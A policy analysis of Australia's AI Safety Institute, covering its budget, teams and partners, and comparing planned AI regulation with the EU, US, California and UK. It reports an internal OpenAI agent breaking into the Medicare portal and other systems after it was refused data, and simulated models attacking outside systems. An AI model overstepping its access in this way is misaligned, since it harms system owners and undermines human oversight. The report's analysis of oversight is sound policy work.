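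But someone in each government has to understand the results. In the British simulations of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the rate of attacks depended heavily on the instructions the model was given. An official deciding whether a power company may use Astra needs to know which instructions resemble the company's own, what tools the model had, and whether it knew the test was a simulation. People who have run such tests will ask these questions, but someone without that experience may pick whichever rate supports a decision already made.

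A state needs far fewer people for this than for a full testing programme, perhaps half a dozen who run small tests regularly to keep their skills up. The evidence that such a team improves decisions is mostly indirect. Japan's economy ministry (METI) concluded in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) that thin staffing and funding had left its institute unable to do enough on safety and security, but the ministry was seeking money for its own project and had an interest in that conclusion. The interruption of British access in September 2026 is more persuasive, because it showed that a partner's results can stop arriving for reasons that neither partner controls.

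Canada also had a problem it could hardly have left to a partner. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but hadn't told the police. The company's account monitoring had detected the danger, but the company failed in deciding what to do next. Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive in March 2026. By April the Canadian institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), though the report does not appear to be public yet. The access came from political pressure after a tragedy in Canada, and an institute in London or Washington would have had much less reason to ask for it.

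## Setting up Australia's AI Safety Institute

Australia signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 alongside Canada, Japan and South Korea. South Korea opened its institute six months later, but the Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI) did not open until 2 June 2026. It is a branch of the federal industry department. It has no legal powers and about a sixteenth of the British institute's funding, so it depends heavily on partners.

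### Seoul, and the guardrails that came first

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to "create or expand" safety institutes, according to a campaigners' press release distributed by Medianet. Australia did not have one. Ed Husic, then industry minister, set up temporary expert bodies, but the independent senator David Pocock complained that Husic had taken no steps towards a permanent institute.

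Husic's better-known plan was for legal guardrails. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and expected one of its advisory bodies to develop them. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have to test it for bias before selling it and keep the records for an inspector. Existing law already forbids discrimination, but someone usually has to show afterwards that it happened.

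The plan stalled after Labor's re-election in 2025. Husic lost the industry ministry to Tim Ayres, and the government was warned to pause work on the guardrails. By November it had abandoned plans for a dedicated AI Act, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Husic continued to argue publicly for one.

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 settled the matter, at least for a while. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. For instance, the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices, and enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act cover some online harms. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for traditional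 ones. In the plan, the government also promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

In the press conference transcribed in Ayres's *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, gave one reason for preferring an institute to new rules. He predicted that any rules made that day would be out of date within six or twelve months. That is a good argument against writing a particular filter design into law, but a much weaker one against a duty to report serious incidents, which doesn't depend on how a model works. Organising regulators by sector also leaves a gap, because no regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model that is good at hacking until somebody uses it to do harm.

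Within a year, the government returned to the idea of binding rules. On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model had breached an Australian government website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "mandatory" safeguards and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

### A branch with four teams

Ayres announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan came out. The announcement suggested that the institute would have some part in enforcing the law. techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* reported a promise that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The plan instead gave it the job of supporting the regulators who ensure compliance.

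Papers that the department later released under freedom of information are blunter. In February 2026 officials told Charlton that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. The released papers, including the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, show that it would be a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, with three functions:

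1. monitoring and analysing AI abilities, risks and harms, partly by testing advanced systems;
2. sharing that evidence across government and tracking how agencies and regulators respond;
3. working with experts at home and abroad on safe development and governance.

The department divided the work among four teams.

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Emerging AI Risks | tracks new abilities, risks and actual harms |
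| Technical AI Safety Evaluation | tests advanced systems and does safety research |
| AI Risk Advisory | advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies |
| AI Regulatory Engagement | handles requests from the public sector, follows legal changes and tracks whether agencies act |

Only one of the four teams does hands-on testing. The others mostly gather information or help the rest of government use it, which makes the Australian institute more of an adviser to regulators than the British one. No team's stated main job is to get developers to repair their safeguards. If the evaluators found that the filter on a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, failed in Vietnamese, they could tell the company and warn the relevant regulators. The institute wouldn't advise the public directly, because it reaches industry and the public mainly through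 the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to adopt AI.

Tracking agencies' responses could help the institute find harms that no regulator is addressing. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, for example, the medicines regulator may regard it as a consumer product, while the consumer regulator regards it as a medical device. Institute staff following the case would notice that neither had acted. The institute can't order either regulator to take the case, although existing regulators are supposed to report gaps in the law to it.

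Some supporters of the institute had expected more. Joseph Mitchell, assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, called it "an important first step" in making sure that AI models, including foreign ones, followed Australian laws and standards. Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* also described a single organisation that would ensure businesses didn't break the rules. Both were fair readings of the announcement, but ten weeks later officials described a body that could not ensure compliance by itself.

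### The missed date for testing

Ayres had expected the institute to be running "early in 2026". In a submission cleared the day before the announcement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that in-house testing of frontier AI would be operational by 30 April 2026. Parts of the institute already existed, including the beginnings of its risk monitoring and international work, but the department still had to buy secure computer systems and hire people who could test models. It listed recruitment interest, procurement and security among the risks.

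On 30 April, the date set for the institute's testing, the federal MP Kate Chaney (2026) wrote in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that it was still "in the process of being set up". The department used much the same words on 25 May. According to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*, the institute became operational on 2 June, about a month after the date set for testing.

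It is harder to tell how late the in-house testing was. In a July speech, published as *AI Safety Forum*, Assistant Minister Charlton announced that the institute, then in its first month of operations, was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners". The institute has its own technical specialists, and its partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. But testing with partners isn't quite the in-house testing the department had promised, and Charlton didn't name a model, describe a test or give a result.

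Hiring probably accounts for some of the delay. The department chose the public service's standard hiring procedures and warned ministers that these would take several months and slow down over the summer holidays. The British institute had faced the same problem and got approval to hire some specialists without open competition. Australian officials could have asked for similar approval before the announcement, since they had known about the Seoul undertaking for 18 months.

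The department recruited experienced people. It appointed Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, to run the institute as general manager for AI governance. Paul Salmon, a professor whom Charlton called a leading international expert, was due to start as safety science research lead in July. Other staff had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. The department also advertised for a head of AI safety research and testing and several research scientists.

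### What A$29.8 million buys

The December 2025 budget update gave the department A$29.8 million over four years, starting in 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Other published totals differ slightly. Weatherall gives A$29.4 million, and Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that a Senate committee heard a figure of A$29.9 million in June 2026.

The funding averages A$7.45 million a year but isn't spread evenly. The institute had only A$3.5 million for 2025–26, which ended four weeks after the institute opened. About A$26.3 million remains for the next three years, or nearly A$8.8 million a year. The ongoing funding of A$7.9 million a year after that would be a cut of about 10%, before inflation.

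The British institute has just over 100 technical staff and, according to the figures before the Senate committee, about A$120 million a year. At the same spending per technical employee, A$7.45 million would support about six. The actual number would probably be higher, since an institute that borrows its partners' tools and computers can spend less on each person.

To make the choices clearer, this section uses a rough budget in which an employee costs A$220,000 a year, including pension contributions and office costs, and secure computers, travel and outside research cost another A$0.9 million. The thorough cyber test costed earlier at US$250,000 comes to about A$340,000. The salary and overhead figures are assumptions, not the department's plans.

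| Staff | Cost of staff | Left for test runs | Thorough cyber tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A$3.3m | A$3.25m | 9 |
| 20 | A$4.4m | A$2.15m | 6 |
| 25 | A$5.5m | A$1.05m | 3 |
| 30 | A$6.6m | nothing | 0 |

With 25 staff divided equally among the four teams, about six people would do the testing. They could run three thorough tests a year, all on cyber risks, leaving no capacity to test for biological or fraud risks. The institute could run more tests if they were less resource-intensive or if partners provided computing time. It could also move people into the technical team, but that would leave fewer to advise regulators.

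Falling prices would make the computing more affordable but would not reduce the staff time needed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the British institute's hardest test network cost about US$50. At that price, the 500 runs in a thorough test would cost around A$34,000. Somebody would still have to check what the model did in each run. If each check took an hour, one test would occupy one person for about 13 weeks, although software can now pick out the passages most worth reading.

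Australia's spending averages about US$5.5 million a year, at the exchange rate implied by the two published versions of the British budget. Canada spends roughly US$7 million a year and Singapore roughly US$8 million. The British institute spends Australia's annual amount in about 23 days.

This seems enough for a team that can run small tests, understand other institutes' results and explain them to ministers. It isn't enough for the "national testing capability" that Charlton described in July, if that means independently testing each new frontier model for the main dangers.

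### What the partners add

Australia's agreement with the British institute is its most useful partnership for testing. Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The two countries aim to share information about AI abilities and testing methods, do joint research and support the International Network, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges.

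Australia didn't need the agreement to download Inspect, the British testing software, or to follow the Engineering Playbook. The agreement could give it information the British don't publish, such as the names of the models and companies behind the findings in their main report on trends. Staff exchanges could matter even more, since an engineer who spends six months attacking safeguards in London will bring back knowledge that isn't in any manual.

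The memorandum can give Australia only what the British have. The British testers, Australia's best source of early results, lost access to new models in September when the White House asked companies not to share them. Australia signed a similar agreement with Canada in May, but Canada's institute is also small and has no large programme of pre-release tests.

Australia also made an agreement with the AI developer Anthropic when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Albanese in Canberra. According to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*, the company will share what it learns about its models' abilities, take part in joint safety evaluations and coordinate research with universities. It will also share data from its Economic Index on how people in different industries use AI. Australia couldn't produce much of this information itself, since only Anthropic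 has its internal test results and usage records. Joint evaluations would give Australian testers some practice with a developer's engineers available to help, but a promise of joint work is much weaker than a fixed number of days to test each unreleased model.

Anthropic is also giving Australian research institutions A$3 million in credits for its models, nearly as much as the institute's first-year budget. The credits are for areas such as genomics and rare disease diagnosis, not for testing AI.

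The same deal covers support for start-ups and possible investment in data centres, and Anthropic plans a Sydney office. The institute's parent department is responsible for attracting that kind of business, so a bad test result could embarrass a company that ministers are courting. The American centre has a similar conflict. The institute could reduce suspicion by deciding before each test what it will publish.

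Two research projects draw on expertise inside Australia. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, is working with the Australian AISI on what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. Similarly, one company's purchasing agent might accept false information from a supplier's agent and pass it to a dozen others, and no single company would see the whole chain. The project is developing a framework for such risks. A small example occurred in the British cyber tests that month, when agents reused one another's accounts.

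CSIRO, the national science agency, leads the other project, with support from the Australian institute and British partners. The project studies how people can oversee AI systems that produce too much work for anyone to review line by line. A branch with perhaps six testers could hardly staff a research programme like this alone. In July, Charlton expected results later in the year.

The institute has promised to publish safety research, but its early public record contains more joint work and plans than findings of its own. In June, the Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* listed reports and joint testing exercises that Australia had contributed to. The exercises covered methods for testing foundation models, how AI works in different languages, and the risks of agents leaking data or committing fraud. Australian researchers had contributed expertise to several of these exercises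 before the institute existed.

### Arguments over size and focus

Hardly anyone objected to the institute. Microsoft, unions and academics welcomed the announcement, and the Business Council of Australia had already called for an institute. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, responded with "Bravo!" The opposition was less enthusiastic, and its industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, wanted Australians protected from AI's risks but said the institute did "not make up for Labor's dithering". He cited Husic's continued support for an AI Act as a sign of mixed messages, and warned that unions might use AI policy to interfere in workplaces.

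The quarrel since then has mostly been about money. Ayres had promised at the launch that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly". At the Senate hearing in June 2026, Pocock compared the institute's budget with those of its British and Canadian counterparts, called the government "out of step with most Australians" on AI, and asked why it hadn't publicly announced Conroy's appointment. Ayres replied that the investment was substantial, that the institute was only one part of the government's plan, and that its capability would "evolve over time". He also pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes were inside government departments. That answers a complaint about independence, but it doesn't explain why Australia's institute is so much smaller.

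Chaney made the most ambitious case for more money, proposing up to A$100 million a year. In Pearls and Irritations, Chaney argued that the British institute had early access to Anthropic's Mythos because of its funding, while Australia had none. Good testers are more useful to a developer than poor ones, but money can't be the whole explanation, because the British institute lost access to new models five months later although its budget had not been cut. Chaney also cited estimates that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, but nobody has shown how much of that would depend on the Australian institute.

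A sudden rise to A$100 million would be hard to spend well. Even 200 people at A$220,000 each would cost only A$44 million, and the department took months to recruit its first few specialists. An extra A$3 million a year would be easier to justify. It would pay for about five more thorough tests and six more testers, roughly doubling the technical team in the 25-person example.

Weatherall also doubted that the budget was enough, and reported strong support for a much larger one among people at the AI Safety Forum in July. Many attendees work on AI safety, so they don't represent taxpayers as a whole, but they do know what the work costs. Weatherall's other proposals would not change the institute's size. They include a digital duty of care, which would legally require online services to deal with some harms, and better access to computing for public-interest research.

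Supporters of the institute also disagree about what it should study. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI safety and had "credibility in Silicon Valley", because other parts of government already deal with current risks. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at Queensland and MIT, asked for enough money for computing and a mission statement centred on frontier risks. Weatherall gave more weight to harms that Australians already face, such as deepfakes, scams and chatbots that isolate teenagers.

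The government has tried to satisfy both camps. The National AI Plan makes the institute responsible for "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and how developers build and train it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses the model. Conroy told the July forum that the institute would work on both, with attention to the most marginalised and vulnerable. Charlton supported the same balance and argued that protecting people would help the industry, because the public won't use technology it distrusts. According to survey figures he cited at the June launch, only 30% of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and 36% trusted it.

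An institute with the British budget could pursue both aims without much strain, but in one with six testers, each month spent on scam chatbots takes time from testing models that can break into networks. Noetel's argument has some force because Australia already has regulators for online safety, consumer goods and medicines, but no other public body has testing frontier models as its main job. The institute could leave most monitoring of everyday harms to those regulators and lend them a tester when a case depends on how a model works. Its testers would then spend most of their time on frontier models, using British methods, and could check the British results that matter most to Australian buyers.

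## Adding legal powers to testing

An institute without legal powers can find a fault and argue for a fix, but the developer decides whether to let the testers in and what to do about their findings. Legislation can change this. A right of access requires developers to hand over models for testing. A duty to test requires them to look for dangers themselves and keep records. A duty to report incidents reveals failures that happen outside any test. Penalties make it expensive to ignore these duties, and a power to stop a release lets an official overrule managers who want to launch with a known weakness.

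The EU has written all of these into law. Australia has announced most of them but hasn't introduced a bill. The US has no such statute for AI, but it has used its export laws to force a company to withdraw two models.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

Early on Friday 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards normally built into OpenAI's public models.

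OpenAI later said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was aggregated and had since become public. The direct harm was therefore small, although the model also got into three other systems, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

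The delay in reporting the incident caused more anger than the damage did. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told no one in Australia for another 29 days, until 2.42am on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AISI heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

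Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations in New York. White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, called it the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and for its slow response.

Testing before release would probably not have prevented this, because the agent was never a product. The most useful legal duties would have covered how OpenAI contained and monitored models on its own systems, and how soon it had to report a failure.

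### What the rapid review recommended

Albanese ordered a review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with several agencies, including the Australian AISI. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had been constructive since the first email, but that the timing and method of that email were inadequate. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November.

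Accepting the review's recommendations committed the Australian government to less than it might seem. Recommendation 3, for example, is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no new duty.

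Under Recommendation 4, the government would explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses, so that companies need not fear incriminating themselves. The protections would be modelled on the "Limited Use" rules in Australian cyber security law. Those rules restrict how officials can use what a company tells the cyber agencies about an attack, so that the company can ask for help without providing evidence for its own prosecution.

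Under Recommendation 8, by contrast, officials are to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company whose model does harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Hacking laws generally depend on intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this break-in. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. With a "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors could examine the company's precautions instead of anyone's intent. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

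The review also recommended closer contact with developers, through staff exchanges and OpenAI's own Australian taskforce. It criticised the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise something this unusual, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. It advised agencies to replace old technology and put fewer systems on the internet, which may do as much as any reporting law to keep the next agent out.

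### The regulator Australia has planned

On the day he released the recommendations, Albanese announced a separate plan for binding rules. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have six duties:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
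- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant" penalties. It would work with the Australian AISI, which has no enforcement powers. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White says the regulator would provide technical oversight and monitor compliance, but the government hasn't said how the two bodies would divide the technical work.

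Another new body, the Office of AI, is designing the rules. Albanese created it inside PM&C on 15 July, two months before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach. In the speech announcing it, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), he gave the office the job of coordinating a set of Australian Standards for AI and said he aimed to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie saw this as a shift from the National AI Plan of December 2025, which had favoured voluntary guidance and changes to existing laws.

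The July speech was mostly about data centres, electricity, water and copyright. The safety duties came later, and *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that they will go into the same legislation. That could delay them, because a senator who accepts incident reporting may still dispute whether AI companies can train on Australian songs. A parliamentary committee on AI, which was also looking at copyright, had until 30 November to report. The government has given no date for the bill, no size for the penalties and no estimate of compliance costs, according to *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026).

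OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the law. Academics mostly welcomed the plan but wanted it to go further. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, called it "a genuinely good first step" in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). But Arora argued that reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened, and that the Medicare case began as a failure of permissions. The agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when a system refused it access. Arora wants companies to document what each agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do.

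Regulators could perhaps demand such a document under the duty to manage serious risks, though the government hasn't said so. Written limits would also need software to enforce them. In the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked outsiders' systems even after it was given clearer instructions about internet access.

Toby Walsh, who had welcomed the institute's announcement a year earlier, doubted that fines would work. He told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. Geoff Webb of Monash asked for a clear rule making those who create and deploy AI systems legally responsible for what the systems do. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, he didn't answer directly.

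### The EU puts the tester inside the enforcer

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, though Albanese described Australia as "a first mover". The EU Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

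The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Officials can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't give them enough information, or if they need to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can request access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code. They can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

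The European system covers all four meanings of "setting a guardrail", because the same office can find a weakness, order a repair, help write a practice and enforce the rules behind it. It isn't a licensing system, since no European official has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, developers give the AI Office a risk report around the time they release each new model, and they normally bring in outside evaluators.

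The Act's duties have applied to developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, but not the start of its enforcement powers. Those powers have been in force for four months, which is too short a time to tell whether the AI Office will use them firmly or has enough skilled testers to challenge a developer's own results.

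### Export controls and a California law

The US federal government has gone furthest in stopping a model, and it did so without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology foreigners can receive, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. The withdrawal came ten days after President Trump signed the order on early access, which sets up a voluntary framework and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

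An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice. The case for this view is fairly strong. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials were approving the lists of partners that could use the most powerful cyber models. Companies have also seen a rival lose two products for nearly three weeks, so they will probably ask the government before they launch their own.

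The comparison with a licence also makes the US framework look slightly better than it is. Someone who applies for a licence to sell medicines can read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. The US framework remains largely secret, so a developer can't check in advance what would satisfy officials. However, the US approach is faster than the EU's. If a model turned out to be far more dangerous than its developer had thought, an export order could probably restrict it before European investigators had finished requesting documents.

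California's law is much more predictable and much weaker. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, describe their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it gives no official the right to test a model or delay its release.

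The Medicare breach is a useful test of these reporting rules. The table assumes that the reporting period starts on 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due by | Would the breach have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 17 August | arguable, since the harm was small and the model was internal |
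| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | probably not |
| Australia's plan | "rapid" | undecided | presumably, but no definition yet |
| What OpenAI did | no fixed limit applied | 10 September | |

California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developer. An agent that copies health statistics and hurts nobody would probably fall outside it, so a short reporting deadline would have made no difference. None of the reporting deadlines covers the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report, so how well Australia's reporting duty works will depend heavily on how strictly the regulator enforces the duty to maintain controls during development.

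### Where British legislation stands

The British government has said since 2024 that it intends to legislate for the most powerful models. According to Heaton (2026), in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, it had not introduced a bill by late September 2026. Two parliamentary committees have pressed the government to move faster.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated law and a single AI regulator that could set policy and enforce it. The committee was particularly worried about liability, because it found that developers were too free to pass it on to the businesses that use their models. Those businesses are often smaller and less able to find faults.

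Several of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November go beyond testing products. The committee wanted controls on how companies train models and use them internally, which is where the Medicare agent came from. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers and stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model's weights, since nobody can undo the release.

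Ministers have chosen a narrower route so far. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. This appears to be the October clause on inspecting foreign AI companies. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow, so the amendment's effect depends on rules that nobody has written yet. Amending a cyber bill is quicker than passing a new AI law, but it would do little about a model that helps someone make a toxin.

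| | Australia (planned) | EU | US federal government | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | companies must allow it | AI Office can demand access | voluntary | companies disclose whether they used it | voluntary; power proposed for cyber |
| Incident reports | "rapid" | required | no general duty for AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | no general duty for AI models |
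| Maximum penalty | undecided | 3% of turnover or €15m | depends on export law | $1m per violation | none specific to frontier models |
| Stopping a model | not announced | restrict, withdraw or recall | used in June 2026 | no | no |

### Larkfield launches in Australia

Suppose the Australian bill passes in 2027 and Larkfield, the invented developer, plans to release a new model on 1 September 2028. Larkfield is based overseas and sells to Australian businesses online.

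| Stage | Larkfield | The institute | The regulator | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: training | keeps security controls, looks for serious risks | advises on which risks matter | checks that a safety framework exists | which models count as frontier |
| July: testing | provides the model | tests it or reviews someone else's test | settles disputes over access | who counts as independent, which version they get and when |
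| August: a fault | proposes a repair | judges whether the repair works | decides whether Larkfield has broken a duty | whether anyone can delay the launch |
| September: release | publishes its updated framework | watches for new abilities and harms | monitors compliance | how much Larkfield can keep secret |
| October: an incident | notifies the government | explains what the model did | investigates and may impose a penalty | the deadline, the definition and the size of the penalty |

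In July the institute's testers find that the output filter blocks 190 of 200 dangerous answers in English but only 52 in Vietnamese. Larkfield says it will fix the problem by Christmas. Without the new law, the institute could only argue with the company. Under the plan, it could also send its evidence to the regulator, which might decide that Larkfield had failed to manage a serious risk. The regulator could then threaten a penalty if the company launched on 1 September with the filter unchanged.

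But none of the six duties requires approval before release, and the government has announced no power to stop a release. If the penalty were A$5 million and a three-month delay would cost Larkfield A$40 million, its managers might launch on time and pay the penalty. A power to order a short delay, say 30 days, would suit a fault like this better than a large fine afterwards. The regulator would need a clear threshold for using that power, and Larkfield would need a fast way to appeal.

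The choice of tester could matter even more. "Independent evaluation" might mean a test by the Australian institute, by its British partner or by a private firm that Larkfield hires. On the rough budget in the previous section, an institute with 25 staff could run three thorough cyber tests a year. If five developers each released three important models a year, it could test only one in five of those models that thoroughly. The law wouldn't by itself increase the institute's capacity. Private firms could do most of the testing if the institute set the method, chose the firms and repeated a few of the tests, while the developers paid.

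In October, an agent that Larkfield is testing internally gets into a Queensland hospital's booking system and reads 300 appointments. Larkfield would have to report this, and a carelessly written law would let it do so by emailing a public inbox. A better law would name a single contact that staff monitor day and night, start the reporting period when anyone at the company has good reason to suspect a breach, and accept a short first report with the details to follow.

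The definition of an incident must also keep the number of reports manageable. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents of similar misbehaviour by AI products. If companies sent Australia 20,000 reports a year, at 15 minutes each, reading alone would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time. The regulator could ask for immediate reports when an agent has reached somebody else's system, and a monthly summary of attempts that the company's own controls stopped.

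### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Developers have voluntarily given the British and American institutes a lot of help, and they would probably be less open with staff who could use what they shared to fine them. Australia's plan to keep its institute separate from the regulator therefore seems sensible.

If Larkfield insists that its Vietnamese filter is good enough, a regulator without technical staff can't tell whether that is true. Its lawyers have to ask someone who can rerun the test, and they may not know which question to ask. The EU avoids this by putting evaluation and enforcement in the same office. Australia could hire a second team of testers for the regulator, but it already struggles to pay for one, and both teams would recruit from the same small group of people.

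Aviation suggests a way to give an investigator strong legal powers without also making it the body that punishes. In Australia, the Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority regulates airlines and pilots. The investigators can compel people to give evidence, but they don't assign blame, and courts generally can't use their reports to decide who was at fault. The comparison is imperfect because airline accidents are hard to hide, while an AI company may be the only one that knows about its own accidents.

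For AI, this would mean that the institute has the right of access and the regulator imposes penalties, with a published rule on what information they share. The institute might report ordinary faults to the developer first and allow 30 days to fix them. It would tell the regulator at once about a danger to life, an attack on an outside system or a company that had misled the testers. Larkfield would then know that it wouldn't be fined immediately for admitting in July that its Vietnamese filter was weak, but that it might be fined if it ignored the problem until September.

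The protections in Recommendation 4 could support such a rule, but they shouldn't be too generous. If a company could avoid any penalty by reporting an incident, it would have less reason to prevent one. The law could make a report inadmissible as evidence but still let the regulator prove the same facts from the company's logs.

Formal separation also wouldn't guarantee that developers would be candid. Both bodies would belong to the same government, and a minister who wanted to look tough after a breach could press the institute for its files. A statute specifying who can see those files would reassure developers more than a promise from the institute's head.

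### Can a small market make foreign developers comply?

Leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, and Australia makes up a small part of their sales. Suppose a developer called Larkfield earns US$20 billion a year worldwide, including US$400 million (2%) from Australia. If meeting its Australian legal duties costs US$10 million a year, Larkfield will almost certainly comply, because even a 10% profit margin on its Australian sales would bring in US$40 million.

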